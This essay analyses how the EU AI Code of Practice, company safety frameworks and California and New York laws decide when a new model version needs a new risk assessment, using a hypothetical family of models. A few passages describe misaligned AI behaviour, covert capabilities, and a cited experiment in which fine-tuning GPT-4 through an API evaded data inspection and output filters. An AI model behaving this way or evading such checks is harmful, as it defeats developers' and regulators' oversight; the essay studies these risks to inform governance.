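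Many firms fine-tune a model without holding its weights. They upload training data through an API, a connection between their software and the developer's. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which the developer hosts the fine-tuned model and charges fees for training and use. This makes it unclear whether the customer or the developer has modified the model. The Commission decides case by case, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor.

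If the clinic supplier made Clinic through Firm A's API, Firm A might therefore count as the modifier. Clinic would then be another version of Base, and Firm A would have to cover it in its risk assessment. The one-third rule would not apply, however much training the supplier ordered. Firm A could become responsible for a very large number of models. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, had more than 18,000 customer organisations by late 2023.

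There is a good case for giving Firm A most of the responsibility here, because it can measure the compute exactly, inspect the training data, test the result and withdraw access. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to monitor fine-tuning for dangerous material, or to carry out extra checks before a customer uses more than, say, 10% of the original compute. Chains of modifications are also easier to follow when every step happens on one company's servers.

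But Firm A may not understand what a customer has done, even if it holds the weights. In one experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, researchers used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, and their method evaded both inspection of the training data and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. More intensive monitoring might catch such attacks, but it could also expose confidential data, such as a clinic's patient records. The customer should therefore keep some responsibility, at least for not deliberately removing safeguards and for telling the developer what the model is for.

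## When a new version needs a new risk assessment

If Firm A counts Base, Chat, Chat 1.1 and Reason as one model, it knows how many sets of documents to keep, but not when to test again. A developer can reassess its models whenever one of them changes enough, or at fixed intervals. Most existing rules combine the two. They differ mainly in how large a change must be to require a reassessment and which earlier version the new one is compared with.

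### The Model Report under the EU Code

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company that signs it should do for each systemic-risk model. Before release, the company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It then sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report.

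The core of the report is a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, together with the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. The company also supplies:

- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- its safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators;
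- a general account of how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

If Firm A already planned to turn Chat into Reason within six months, the AI Office should therefore learn something about Reason from the report on Chat.

Even a single report covering several versions has to describe each version that is on the market or about to be, including how its risks and safeguards differ, and compare test scores across versions. The risk assessment covers the versions that together create the model's systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, copies of those with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. Firm A would probably concentrate on Reason and an internal copy of it that does not refuse requests, as well as Chat if Chat has many users.

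Two separate models can share a report only if the risk assessment and safeguards for one cannot be understood without reference to the other. A developer with two unrelated systemic-risk models therefore has to write two reports, though the second can refer to information the AI Office already has.

### Which changes require an update

A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument for accepting the risks. One example in the Code is further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or behaviour. New tools, more computing power for generating answers, a serious incident or better evaluation methods can also be grounds for an update, even if the weights stay the same. Each update requires another full risk assessment, but the company can reuse any earlier work that still applies.

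| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First release | full assessment before release; report to the AI Office by the day of release |
| The company deliberately changes the model enough to require an update | new assessment and updated report complete before it releases the change |
| Another event undermines the argument | within a reasonable time after the company learns of it |
| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions |
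| The company has approved an updated report | access for the AI Office within five business days |

If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver a report up to 15 business days late. It must still provide an interim version at once, with its reasons for releasing the model.

Chat 1.1 probably needs no immediate update to its risk assessment, provided Firm A has seen no sign that the model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially. Reason almost certainly needs a new assessment, because Firm A trained it specifically to be more capable. Firm A would have to finish that assessment before releasing Reason, even though Reason is legally a version of Base.

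The six-month deadline is stricter about small changes. A company can skip this update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools "have not changed", and the Code does not add "materially". Chat 1.1 could be too minor a change to require an immediate update but still prevent Firm A from using this exception. Firm A could still skip the update if the model qualified as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the firm had identified, or if the firm were going to release a more capable model within a month.

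Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at points they choose and justify in advance, for example after a certain amount of time or training compute. These tests are the main way a company would discover that an apparently minor version is not minor, so it is important to choose these points well.

### Conditions for "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is no riskier than one the company has already assessed. In these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so Firm A can compare Chat 1.1 with Chat even though the Commission counts them as the same model.

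The earlier version must first qualify as a "safe reference model" for the risk in question. Samwald and colleagues give three conditions, all of which it must meet:

1. It was on the market before publication of the Code's safety chapter in July 2025. Alternatively, it has completed the full assessment, the company has found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. It also assumes it for another firm's model if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
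3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new version must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the risks, the company does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the new version could cause this kind of harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or below those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.
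3. The company knows of no difference between the two that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The company also has to leave a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

A version that qualifies does not need evaluations by independent outside experts, and the company does not have to give outside researchers free access to it for monitoring after release. The company can also skip publishing a summary of the Model Report and, if the version qualifies for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates. The company still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and explain to the AI Office why the comparison is justified.

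Chat 1.1 probably meets the conditions if Chat has been through a full assessment, but the small amount of added compute does not establish this. Firm A added 10^23 FLOP, about the upper estimate for the compute used to train R1 from DeepSeek-V3. Base is much larger than V3, so the same amount of training might achieve less, but only testing can show whether it did.

The third condition for the new version covers only differences the company knows about. An update could make Chat 1.1 misaligned without raising its scores on tests of biology or hacking. Firm A could then treat it as similarly safe because nobody had checked its behaviour. Adding a behavioural benchmark for the risk of losing control of a model would largely fix this weakness at little cost.

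Reason probably fails the second condition for at least some risks, because gains in science and programming like R1's would matter for biological weapons and cyberattacks. But companies apply the conditions to each risk separately, so Reason might still meet them for, say, harmful manipulation. Firm A could then do without outside evaluators for manipulation but would still need them for cyberattacks.

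The rules are looser for models released before July 2025. If Firm A first sold Chat in June 2025, Chat could serve as a reference without having had the full assessment, as long as Firm A had no other reason to doubt its safety. This was convenient when the Code was new, but it means a model released in 2026 can avoid outside evaluation because it resembles one that no outsider evaluated under the Code.

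A reference can also lose its status, for example after an incident that reveals an unacceptable risk. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete all the work it skipped.

### Anthropic's triggers in 2024

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once used more precise triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, provided for a quick preliminary assessment of new and existing models. A comprehensive assessment followed if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two findings was enough:

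- On automated tests in risky fields, the model had improved by the equivalent of at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model, such as better prompts, had accumulated.

Effective compute combines the amount of training compute with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. A model trained with twice as much compute as another, using methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment in other cases. Otherwise, the policy required no further testing.

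Reason has 1.22 times Chat's training compute, so a rule based on raw compute would not come close to requiring a new assessment. Anthropic's rule might have required one, because it measured the gain through test performance. Chat 1.1 would probably have needed only the preliminary assessment, unless six months of improvements had built up.

Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no good way to measure the combined effect of these improvements. It doubled the interval from three months to six after finding that frequent evaluations took teams' time away from more thorough testing and better methods. This is useful evidence against testing as often as possible, though Anthropic has an interest in testing less often.

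Company triggers are also easy to change. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the EU Code with company frameworks, including OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. The comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic has issued five more versions since then.

### Risk reports every three to six months

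Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with every new model. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports.

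The policy requires an assessment of every model in the report, but Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify each grouping. The policy does not define "similar" by a score or an amount of compute. It also suggests that future regulation could let a developer provide one analysis for a broad category of models.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, without waiting for its next report, when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish one.

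Other models could be in use for about seven months before a risk report has to cover them. If Anthropic releases a model the day after the date that one report covers, that report may appear 30 days later and the next one six months after that. A public version that Anthropic released and withdrew between the dates that two reports cover might never appear in a risk report, although it could have its own system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safety.

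Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, groups several models in one assessment. Its main argument about misalignment concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. This argument and the surrounding analysis take up nearly 60 pages, while Anthropic's other models get little more than one. It makes sense to focus on the strongest models if weaker ones are less able to cause harm unnoticed, but a weaker model can still be more inclined to behave badly.

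The report also uses evidence from one generation of models to support conclusions about the next. Anthropic bases its case against severe hidden misalignment partly on experience with its earlier models. It also gives separate arguments based on how it trained the newer models and what its alignment tests found. It acknowledges as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with older models much less informative.

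A report on the whole company can reveal problems that have little to do with any particular version. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights the company's disclosure that its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. A gap that long probably spanned several releases, and tests of each new model's abilities would not necessarily have found it.

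### Two versions in one system card

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are good candidates for shared testing because, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, they are the same underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved for work in these fields.

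Anthropic covered the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in one system card and assessed their cybersecurity abilities together. When it compared them with its Claude Opus 5 model, it used results for Mythos 5.1. In principle, a developer in this position needs to test for dangerous abilities only once, on the version with fewer safeguards, because safeguards can hide a model's abilities but do not add new ones. Tests of the safeguards have to use the public version, since most people will use that one.

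This reasoning doesn't extend to Chat and Reason, because they have different weights and Reason has abilities that Chat lacks. Firm A could test Reason for dangerous capabilities and assume that Chat is no more capable, but it would have to test the behaviour of both. Reinforcement learning may have made Reason safer or less safe than Chat. It apparently made R1 less safe than V3 on DeepSeek's own test.

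Moving from version 5.1 to 5.2 did require new work. METR, an independent evaluator of advanced AI models, tested an early copy of Mythos 5.2. In a summary published with the release on 9 November, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. These observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, so even a new outside evaluation may apply to a slightly different version from the one people use.

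Anthropic's alignment argument for 5.2 is an update to the previous assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, says it is given "as a delta", meaning that it covers what has changed. This saves effort and can make the important changes easier to find, but readers then have to check that the earlier assessment still holds.

The earlier assessment that a new version relies on can change within weeks. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic argued that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no worrying new alignment properties. This is close to the EU Code's test for a similarly safe model. Three weeks later, in its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater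 uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The comparison may still have been correct, but the rating it relied on was out of date.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of these grouped assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that Anthropic also meant to apply to future models within a specified scope. The next report, in February 2026, covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model" might cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026).

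Grouping models by capability makes sense for automated research, because a weaker model is less able to do the work. It is less convincing for misalignment, because a less capable model does not necessarily behave better. In the experiments with insecure code, training made models behave much worse without making them more capable.

METR's October review of the August report covered misalignment, a risk that Anthropic had rated as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined an argument whose first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at acting unnoticed. Anthropic lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

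A risk assessment that relies on a model's limited capability should not automatically carry over to a substantially stronger model. Anthropic can reasonably reuse its earlier assessment for Opus 5, which is no more capable overall than Fable 5. That assessment is weaker support for Mythos 5.2, given the improvement METR found. For Mythos 5.2, an update that only describes what changed might not be enough, because the change could undermine the first claim in the original argument.

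The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Grouping the models means that one wrong judgement can affect all of them, although it did not cause this disagreement.

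METR also published the reviews late, 14 and 16 weeks after the date the August report covers. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after the second review. When a company releases models this often, outside review of a periodic report is a better check on its methods than on its newest model.

METR has also tried assessing companies instead of one model at a time. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. This approach can cover internal systems that customers never see. Some legislative proposals would require developers to report periodically.

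### How small changes add up

There are good reasons not to repeat the whole assessment for each version. The Code suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. A developer that updated its model every month would have about 21 business days between releases, so its evaluators would rarely finish one assessment before starting the next. For an update like Chat 1.1, they would mostly be confirming results they already had.

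But a series of small updates can amount to a large one. Suppose a developer releases four updates in five months, each equivalent to a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute. No update comes near a fourfold increase over the version before it, but the fourth is equivalent to a 5.1-fold increase (1.5^4) over the original. Anthropic's 2024 policy would have caught this, because it compared each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment.

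The EU Code is less clear. A safe reference model must normally have completed the full assessment, which suggests that a company can't use Chat as the reference for Chat 1.1, then Chat 1.1 for Chat 1.2, and so on. But the Code does not state whether a version that skipped outside evaluation because it was similarly safe has completed the full assessment. If it has, negligible differences between versions could add up until the newest was very different from the first. The AI Office should require companies to compare every version with one that had all the tests.

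Anthropic's current policy has a similar problem. A new model needs a separate analysis only if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly. Analyses in system cards count, so each new card can raise the capability level that the next model must significantly exceed. The periodic reports limit how long this can continue, but only if Anthropic examines the combined change rather than just adding up the separate cards' conclusions.

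Firm A's two later models would come out as follows under these rules:

| Rule | Chat 1.1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: immediate update | probably not required | full assessment before release |
| EU Code: lighter treatment, with Chat as the reference | probably available | probably unavailable for risks that its new abilities affect |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | preliminary assessment only, unless six months of improvements had accumulated | comprehensive assessment if tests showed a large enough gain, or after six months |
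| Anthropic's 2026 policy | covered in the next risk report, probably together with Chat | separate analysis if Firm A judged it significantly more capable; otherwise covered in the next risk report |

All of these rules work better for Reason than for an update that changes behaviour but not ability. Fine-tuning on a few thousand bad examples could make Chat 1.1 misaligned straight away, with no gradual build-up for a six-month review to catch. The developer would need to run a short set of behavioural tests on every release. These would take far less time than a full assessment, and a poor result would be a reason to do one before release.

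## US state laws that combine a model threshold with a developer test

California law determines whether a company is covered by counting the compute used to build its models and then checking its revenue. New York will apply nearly the same tests from January 2027. California largely lets each covered company decide which new versions of a model need a new public report. Both states' laws followed a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have made the developer of a large model partly responsible for versions other people made from it.

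The vetoed bill and both laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, which provisionally used it to determine which developers had to report to the federal government.

### SB 1047 and other people's versions

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have regulated "covered models". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two versions of the definition. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold.

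After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the performance test and added cost limits. Under the final bill, a developer could create a covered model in either of two ways:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million;
- fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

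Developers would have calculated these costs from average market prices for cloud computing. According to the legal analysis, any model above 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million, so the first cost limit would have excluded no such models in the short term. But at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a model would have needed about 1.4×10^26 FLOP to be covered. That figure would have risen as computing became cheaper. A state agency could have adjusted the compute thresholds from 2027, but only a new law could have changed the dollar amounts.

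The bill also defined "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software and copies with a limited amount of fine-tuning. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. A firm whose fine-tuning passed both limits above became the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties.

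Suppose Base had used 1.1×10^26 FLOP and cost $110 million, enough to make it a covered model. Clinic would have been a derivative, and Firm A would have had to consider the possible effects of such changes. Firm D would have been responsible for Extended because it added 4×10^25 FLOP. But if another firm had added 2.9×10^25 FLOP, Firm A would have remained responsible. At Mini's rate of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP ($6 million for 6×10^24), that firm's training would have cost $29 million.

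Developers of open-weight models objected that they can't see or stop what other people do with published weights, and they feared that liability for the results would make publishing too risky. This objection is strong for a $29 million training project that the original developer knew nothing about, but weaker for the removal of a model's refusals, which any developer can expect and can test before release. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public. The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee.

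Base actually used only 9×10^25 FLOP, so it would not have been a covered model and Clinic would not have been a covered derivative. The fine-tuning rule would not have applied to Extended either, because it covered only fine-tunes of covered models. The bill could have covered Reason and Extended only if compute from their earlier training counted towards the 10^26 threshold, and the definition did not specify whether it did.

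Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which advised policymakers to plan for changing their threshold values and, if necessary, replacing compute with another measure.

### SB 53 counts later training

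The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It regulates "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data.

SB 53 is clearer than SB 1047 about later training. Its compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Reason's total is therefore 1.11×10^26, the sum of the training of Base (9×10^25), the training that turned Base into Chat (10^24) and Reason's own reinforcement learning (2×10^25). This makes Reason a frontier model, although Base and Chat are not. Reason crossed the threshold 45% of the way through its reinforcement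 learning.

California therefore counts each version separately, so Chat remains outside the law even if nearly all of Firm A's customers use it. Under the EU's one-model rule, a version that crosses the threshold seems to bring earlier versions into scope too. California's approach avoids imposing duties on a weaker product because of a stronger one, but it can cover one product and exempt another when the two share 82% of their compute.

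Mini is far below the threshold, at 6×10^24 FLOP even counting the compute for its synthetic data. SB 53 does not mention the compute used to train a teacher model.

Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), criticises compute thresholds for missing models that inherit their abilities with little compute, through distillation or through compression methods such as quantization. The criticism fits Mini well but compressed copies less well, at least in California, where a quantized copy of Reason presumably remains a frontier model because it is still a product of Reason's original training.

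### Whose compute makes a frontier developer

SB 53's duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on it to meet the 10^26 threshold. For Extended, the question is whether Firm D can meet this test with compute that Firm A used.

The words "has used" suggest that only Firm D's own compute counts. Firm D could be covered if the reference to the threshold also incorporated the rule that adds compute from the original training run to compute from later modifications. The first reading is stronger because, if inherited compute counted, everyone who trained a frontier model would automatically meet the extra condition, making it redundant.

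On that reading, Extended is a frontier model without a frontier developer. Its compute totals 1.3×10^26 FLOP, but Firm A used 9×10^25 of it and Firm D used 4×10^25. Firm A is a frontier developer because of Reason, but SB 53 makes it responsible only for its own frontier models, so nobody has to publish a report on Extended or tell the state about a serious incident involving it.

The developer test is useful because it can exempt those who only fine-tune a large model. Suppose the clinic supplier fine-tuned Reason instead of Chat, with the same 10^21 FLOP. The resulting model's total training compute would exceed 10^26 FLOP, and it would probably be a frontier model. Without the developer test, the supplier would have the duties of a frontier developer after about $1,000 of training. So would anyone who fine-tuned a sufficiently large open model.

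But SB 53 treats firms that make very different modifications alike. Two unrelated firms could each contribute 9×10^25 FLOP to a model, for a total of 1.8×10^26, and neither would be a frontier developer. Under the EU's one-third rule, the second firm would clearly be the provider of the modified model. A second test for firms that make large modifications, like SB 1047's limit of 3×10^25 FLOP, would cover the second firm and Firm D without affecting the clinic supplier. To cover Firm D, the test would have to apply when the finished model is above 10^26 FLOP, even if the original was not.

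A developer also can't avoid the law by calling its last stage of training a modification. If Firm A itself had made Extended, all the compute would have been its own and the law would have covered the firm. If Firm A already planned Reason when it started training Base, the words "intends to use" could arguably have made it a frontier developer from that point, long before any model crossed the threshold.

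### The $500 million revenue test

The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a large company cannot avoid these duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

Revenue matters only for developers that have used enough compute to be frontier developers. Firm D has not, so it would have no duties for Extended even if its revenue were $2 billion. A start-up that spent $1 billion on training before it had many customers would be a frontier developer, but not a large one. If its revenue then rose from $400 million in 2026 to $700 million in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer in January 2028.

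Revenue is easier to check than training compute, and a revenue test exempts companies that may not be able to afford a large compliance team. But revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require additional legislation.

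### Duties per company and per release

SB 53 attaches some duties to the company as a whole and others to each significant release:

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks | large frontier developers | one framework for the company's frontier models, reviewed at least once a year |
| Publish a basic transparency report | all frontier developers | by the time a new or substantially modified frontier model is deployed |
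| Add summaries of risk assessments and their results | large frontier developers | with each transparency report |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use | large frontier developers | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | all frontier developers | within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

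The basic transparency report is short and covers matters such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also describe how much it involved outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information, so companies that already publish one for every major release have little extra to write.

If Firm A's revenue is above $500 million, it needs one framework, covering Reason, and a transparency report by the time it deploys Reason. It doesn't need a report for Chat 1.1, because it is not a frontier model. If Firm A later updated Reason with another 10^23 FLOP, the result would be a frontier model, but Firm A would need a new report only if the update was a substantial modification.

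An earlier draft of SB 53 was closer to regulating the developer as a whole. In July 2025, the bill still defined catastrophic risk by reference to any of a large developer's foundation models, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee reported in September 2025 that the bill had since been changed to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold. The earlier wording could have covered Chat and perhaps Mini, because the same company also makes Reason.

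SB 53 has no category like SB 1047's "covered model derivative", but a frontier developer may still have to consider other people's modifications to its models. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, and catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's deployment will contribute to a disaster. If Firm A published Reason's weights, its risk assessment should therefore consider foreseeable modifications. Firm A would have to explain how it manages those risks and follow its framework, but SB 53 does not impose SB 1047's general duty of care over derivatives, which resolves much of the open-weight developers' objection.

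### How companies interpret "substantially modified"

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports for substantially modified models, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to publish their criteria.

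California applies the same reporting duty to new models and new versions, so unlike the EU, it does not need to decide which of the two a release is. It only has to separate substantial changes from minor ones. A company's own test can take account of how it trains its models, which a fixed compute threshold cannot. But two companies could make the same change and disagree about whether it is substantial, while both following their frameworks. A company that must follow its own framework also has a reason to keep the test vague.

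OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, is the company's framework under both SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. It does not contain the words "substantially modified". Its closest provision adopts the EU Code's rule on updating a model's safety report, including the example of post-training that materially changes capabilities, but OpenAI limits that commitment to models subject to the EU AI Act.

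OpenAI's framework describes the safety report and California's transparency report as the same document, so the company may intend to use the same test in both places. The omission makes little practical difference for a model sold in both markets, but a model released only in the United States would have no stated test. OpenAI also commits only to determining every six months whether its most capable models need updated reports. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not "materially" changed, which is a broader exception than the Code's.

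A test based on capabilities should catch a reasoning upgrade like R1's, but could miss a narrow fine-tune that makes a model misaligned. The general wording of OpenAI's framework could cover such a fine-tune, since misalignment might undermine the reasons for accepting a model's risks. The framework provides for lighter tests of updated models, but does not commit OpenAI to running them for every update.

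Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In the announcement, it supported a federal requirement to update system cards when models are "substantially modified", but didn't explain how large a change would count. Anthropic already publishes a system card when it launches a new model, so the phrase matters more when a company changes a model without giving it a new version number, which outsiders may not notice.

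In the best-known dispute under SB 53 in 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The model was markedly better at coding than earlier versions, according to OpenAI's own benchmark results, and was the first that OpenAI placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. It would be hard to argue that a new release with changes this large needed no new report, so the case does not help to show how small a change can be and still count as a substantial modification.

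### New York's 2025 distillation clause

New York tried to cover small models that learn from large ones. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to one of the first kind, if its compute cost more than $5 million.

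The Act defined knowledge distillation as supervised training of a smaller model, using a larger model or its outputs, to give the smaller one "similar or equivalent capabilities". The cost threshold for the smaller model was one twentieth of the threshold for the larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a smaller, tenfold reduction for compute thresholds.

The clause would not have covered Mini, although Mini seems to be just the kind of model it was written for. "Compute cost" included only the final training run. Firm A spent about $2 million of Mini's $6 million on generating data with Reason, which left $4 million for training. It could have trained Mini for nearly 25% longer without reaching the $5 million limit. The clause also gave no way to decide whether two models' capabilities were similar overall if a small model matched its teacher in mathematics but not in general knowledge.

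The same definition of cost made it unclear whether Reason was covered. At $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, Reason's training cost $111 million in total, but the last stage cost only $20 million. If "final training run" meant the last stage, Reason would have been below the cost limit, and its students could not have been covered either. A broader reading makes more sense, because the phrase was probably meant to exclude experiments and failed runs, and leaving out pre-training would have exempted most reasoning models however capable they were.

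The developer test narrowed the distillation clause further. The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A newcomer that distilled Reason into a $6 million model would have had no duties until it had made 17 such models and passed $100 million. In effect, the clause mostly covered small models from companies that had already trained a very large one.

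The 2025 Act probably would not have covered Firm D either. The firm spent about $40 million on Extended, so it was not a large developer even if Extended counted as a frontier model.

### What New York changed and kept

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature and signed them on 27 March 2026. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

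The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaces the original text and copies California's main definitions almost word for word. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but removes the $100 million cost limit and the distillation clause. New York now also has California's $500 million revenue test and the duty to report on new and "substantially modified" frontier models.

Removing the cost limit broadens the law in one respect, because a model above 10^26 FLOP now counts however cheap it was to train. This will matter more as the price of compute falls. The distillation clause, which was also removed, was the only provision in either state aimed directly at models like Mini, although it would not have covered Mini itself. A better version could have counted the cost of generating the training data and applied to any firm that distilled a frontier model above a certain size.

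The amendments also removed a rule in the 2025 text that if a developer sold all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer took over its duties. The new definition of a frontier developer depends on who trained the model, so if Firm A sold Reason outright, the buyer would not become a frontier developer just by owning it. New York requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when a model changes hands, but that does not clearly make the buyer responsible for the risk assessment.

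This disclosure statement has no equivalent among SB 53's duties for developers. Every large frontier developer must file one with an office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it at least every two years and help pay for the office. The statement covers the company as a whole, including its owners and contacts. The Act does not specifically require a list of models, but the office can ask for additional information. Asking which models share a base would be useful, since outsiders often cannot tell.

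### The example family in California and New York

The table assumes that Firm A's revenue is above $500 million, that compute costs $1 million per 10^24 FLOP and that Firm A offers its models in both states.

| Model | SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | not covered | not a frontier model | not a frontier model |
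| Reason | covered if earlier training counts | frontier model; Firm A has duties | frontier model if the "final training run" includes pre-training |
| Mini | not covered | not a frontier model | not a frontier model, because its training cost $4 million |
| Clinic | not covered, because Base is not | not a frontier model | not a frontier model |
| Extended | covered only if Firm A's training counts | frontier model, but Firm D is not a frontier developer | Firm D is not a large developer |

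If Base had used slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, Clinic would be a frontier model in both states. The clinic supplier would still have no duties, because it used so little compute itself. Firm A would need reports for Base and for any new or substantially modified versions it sold, such as Reason.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scope as identical apart from a few qualifiers in New York's. New York's Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities. These qualifiers do not change the results for the five models.

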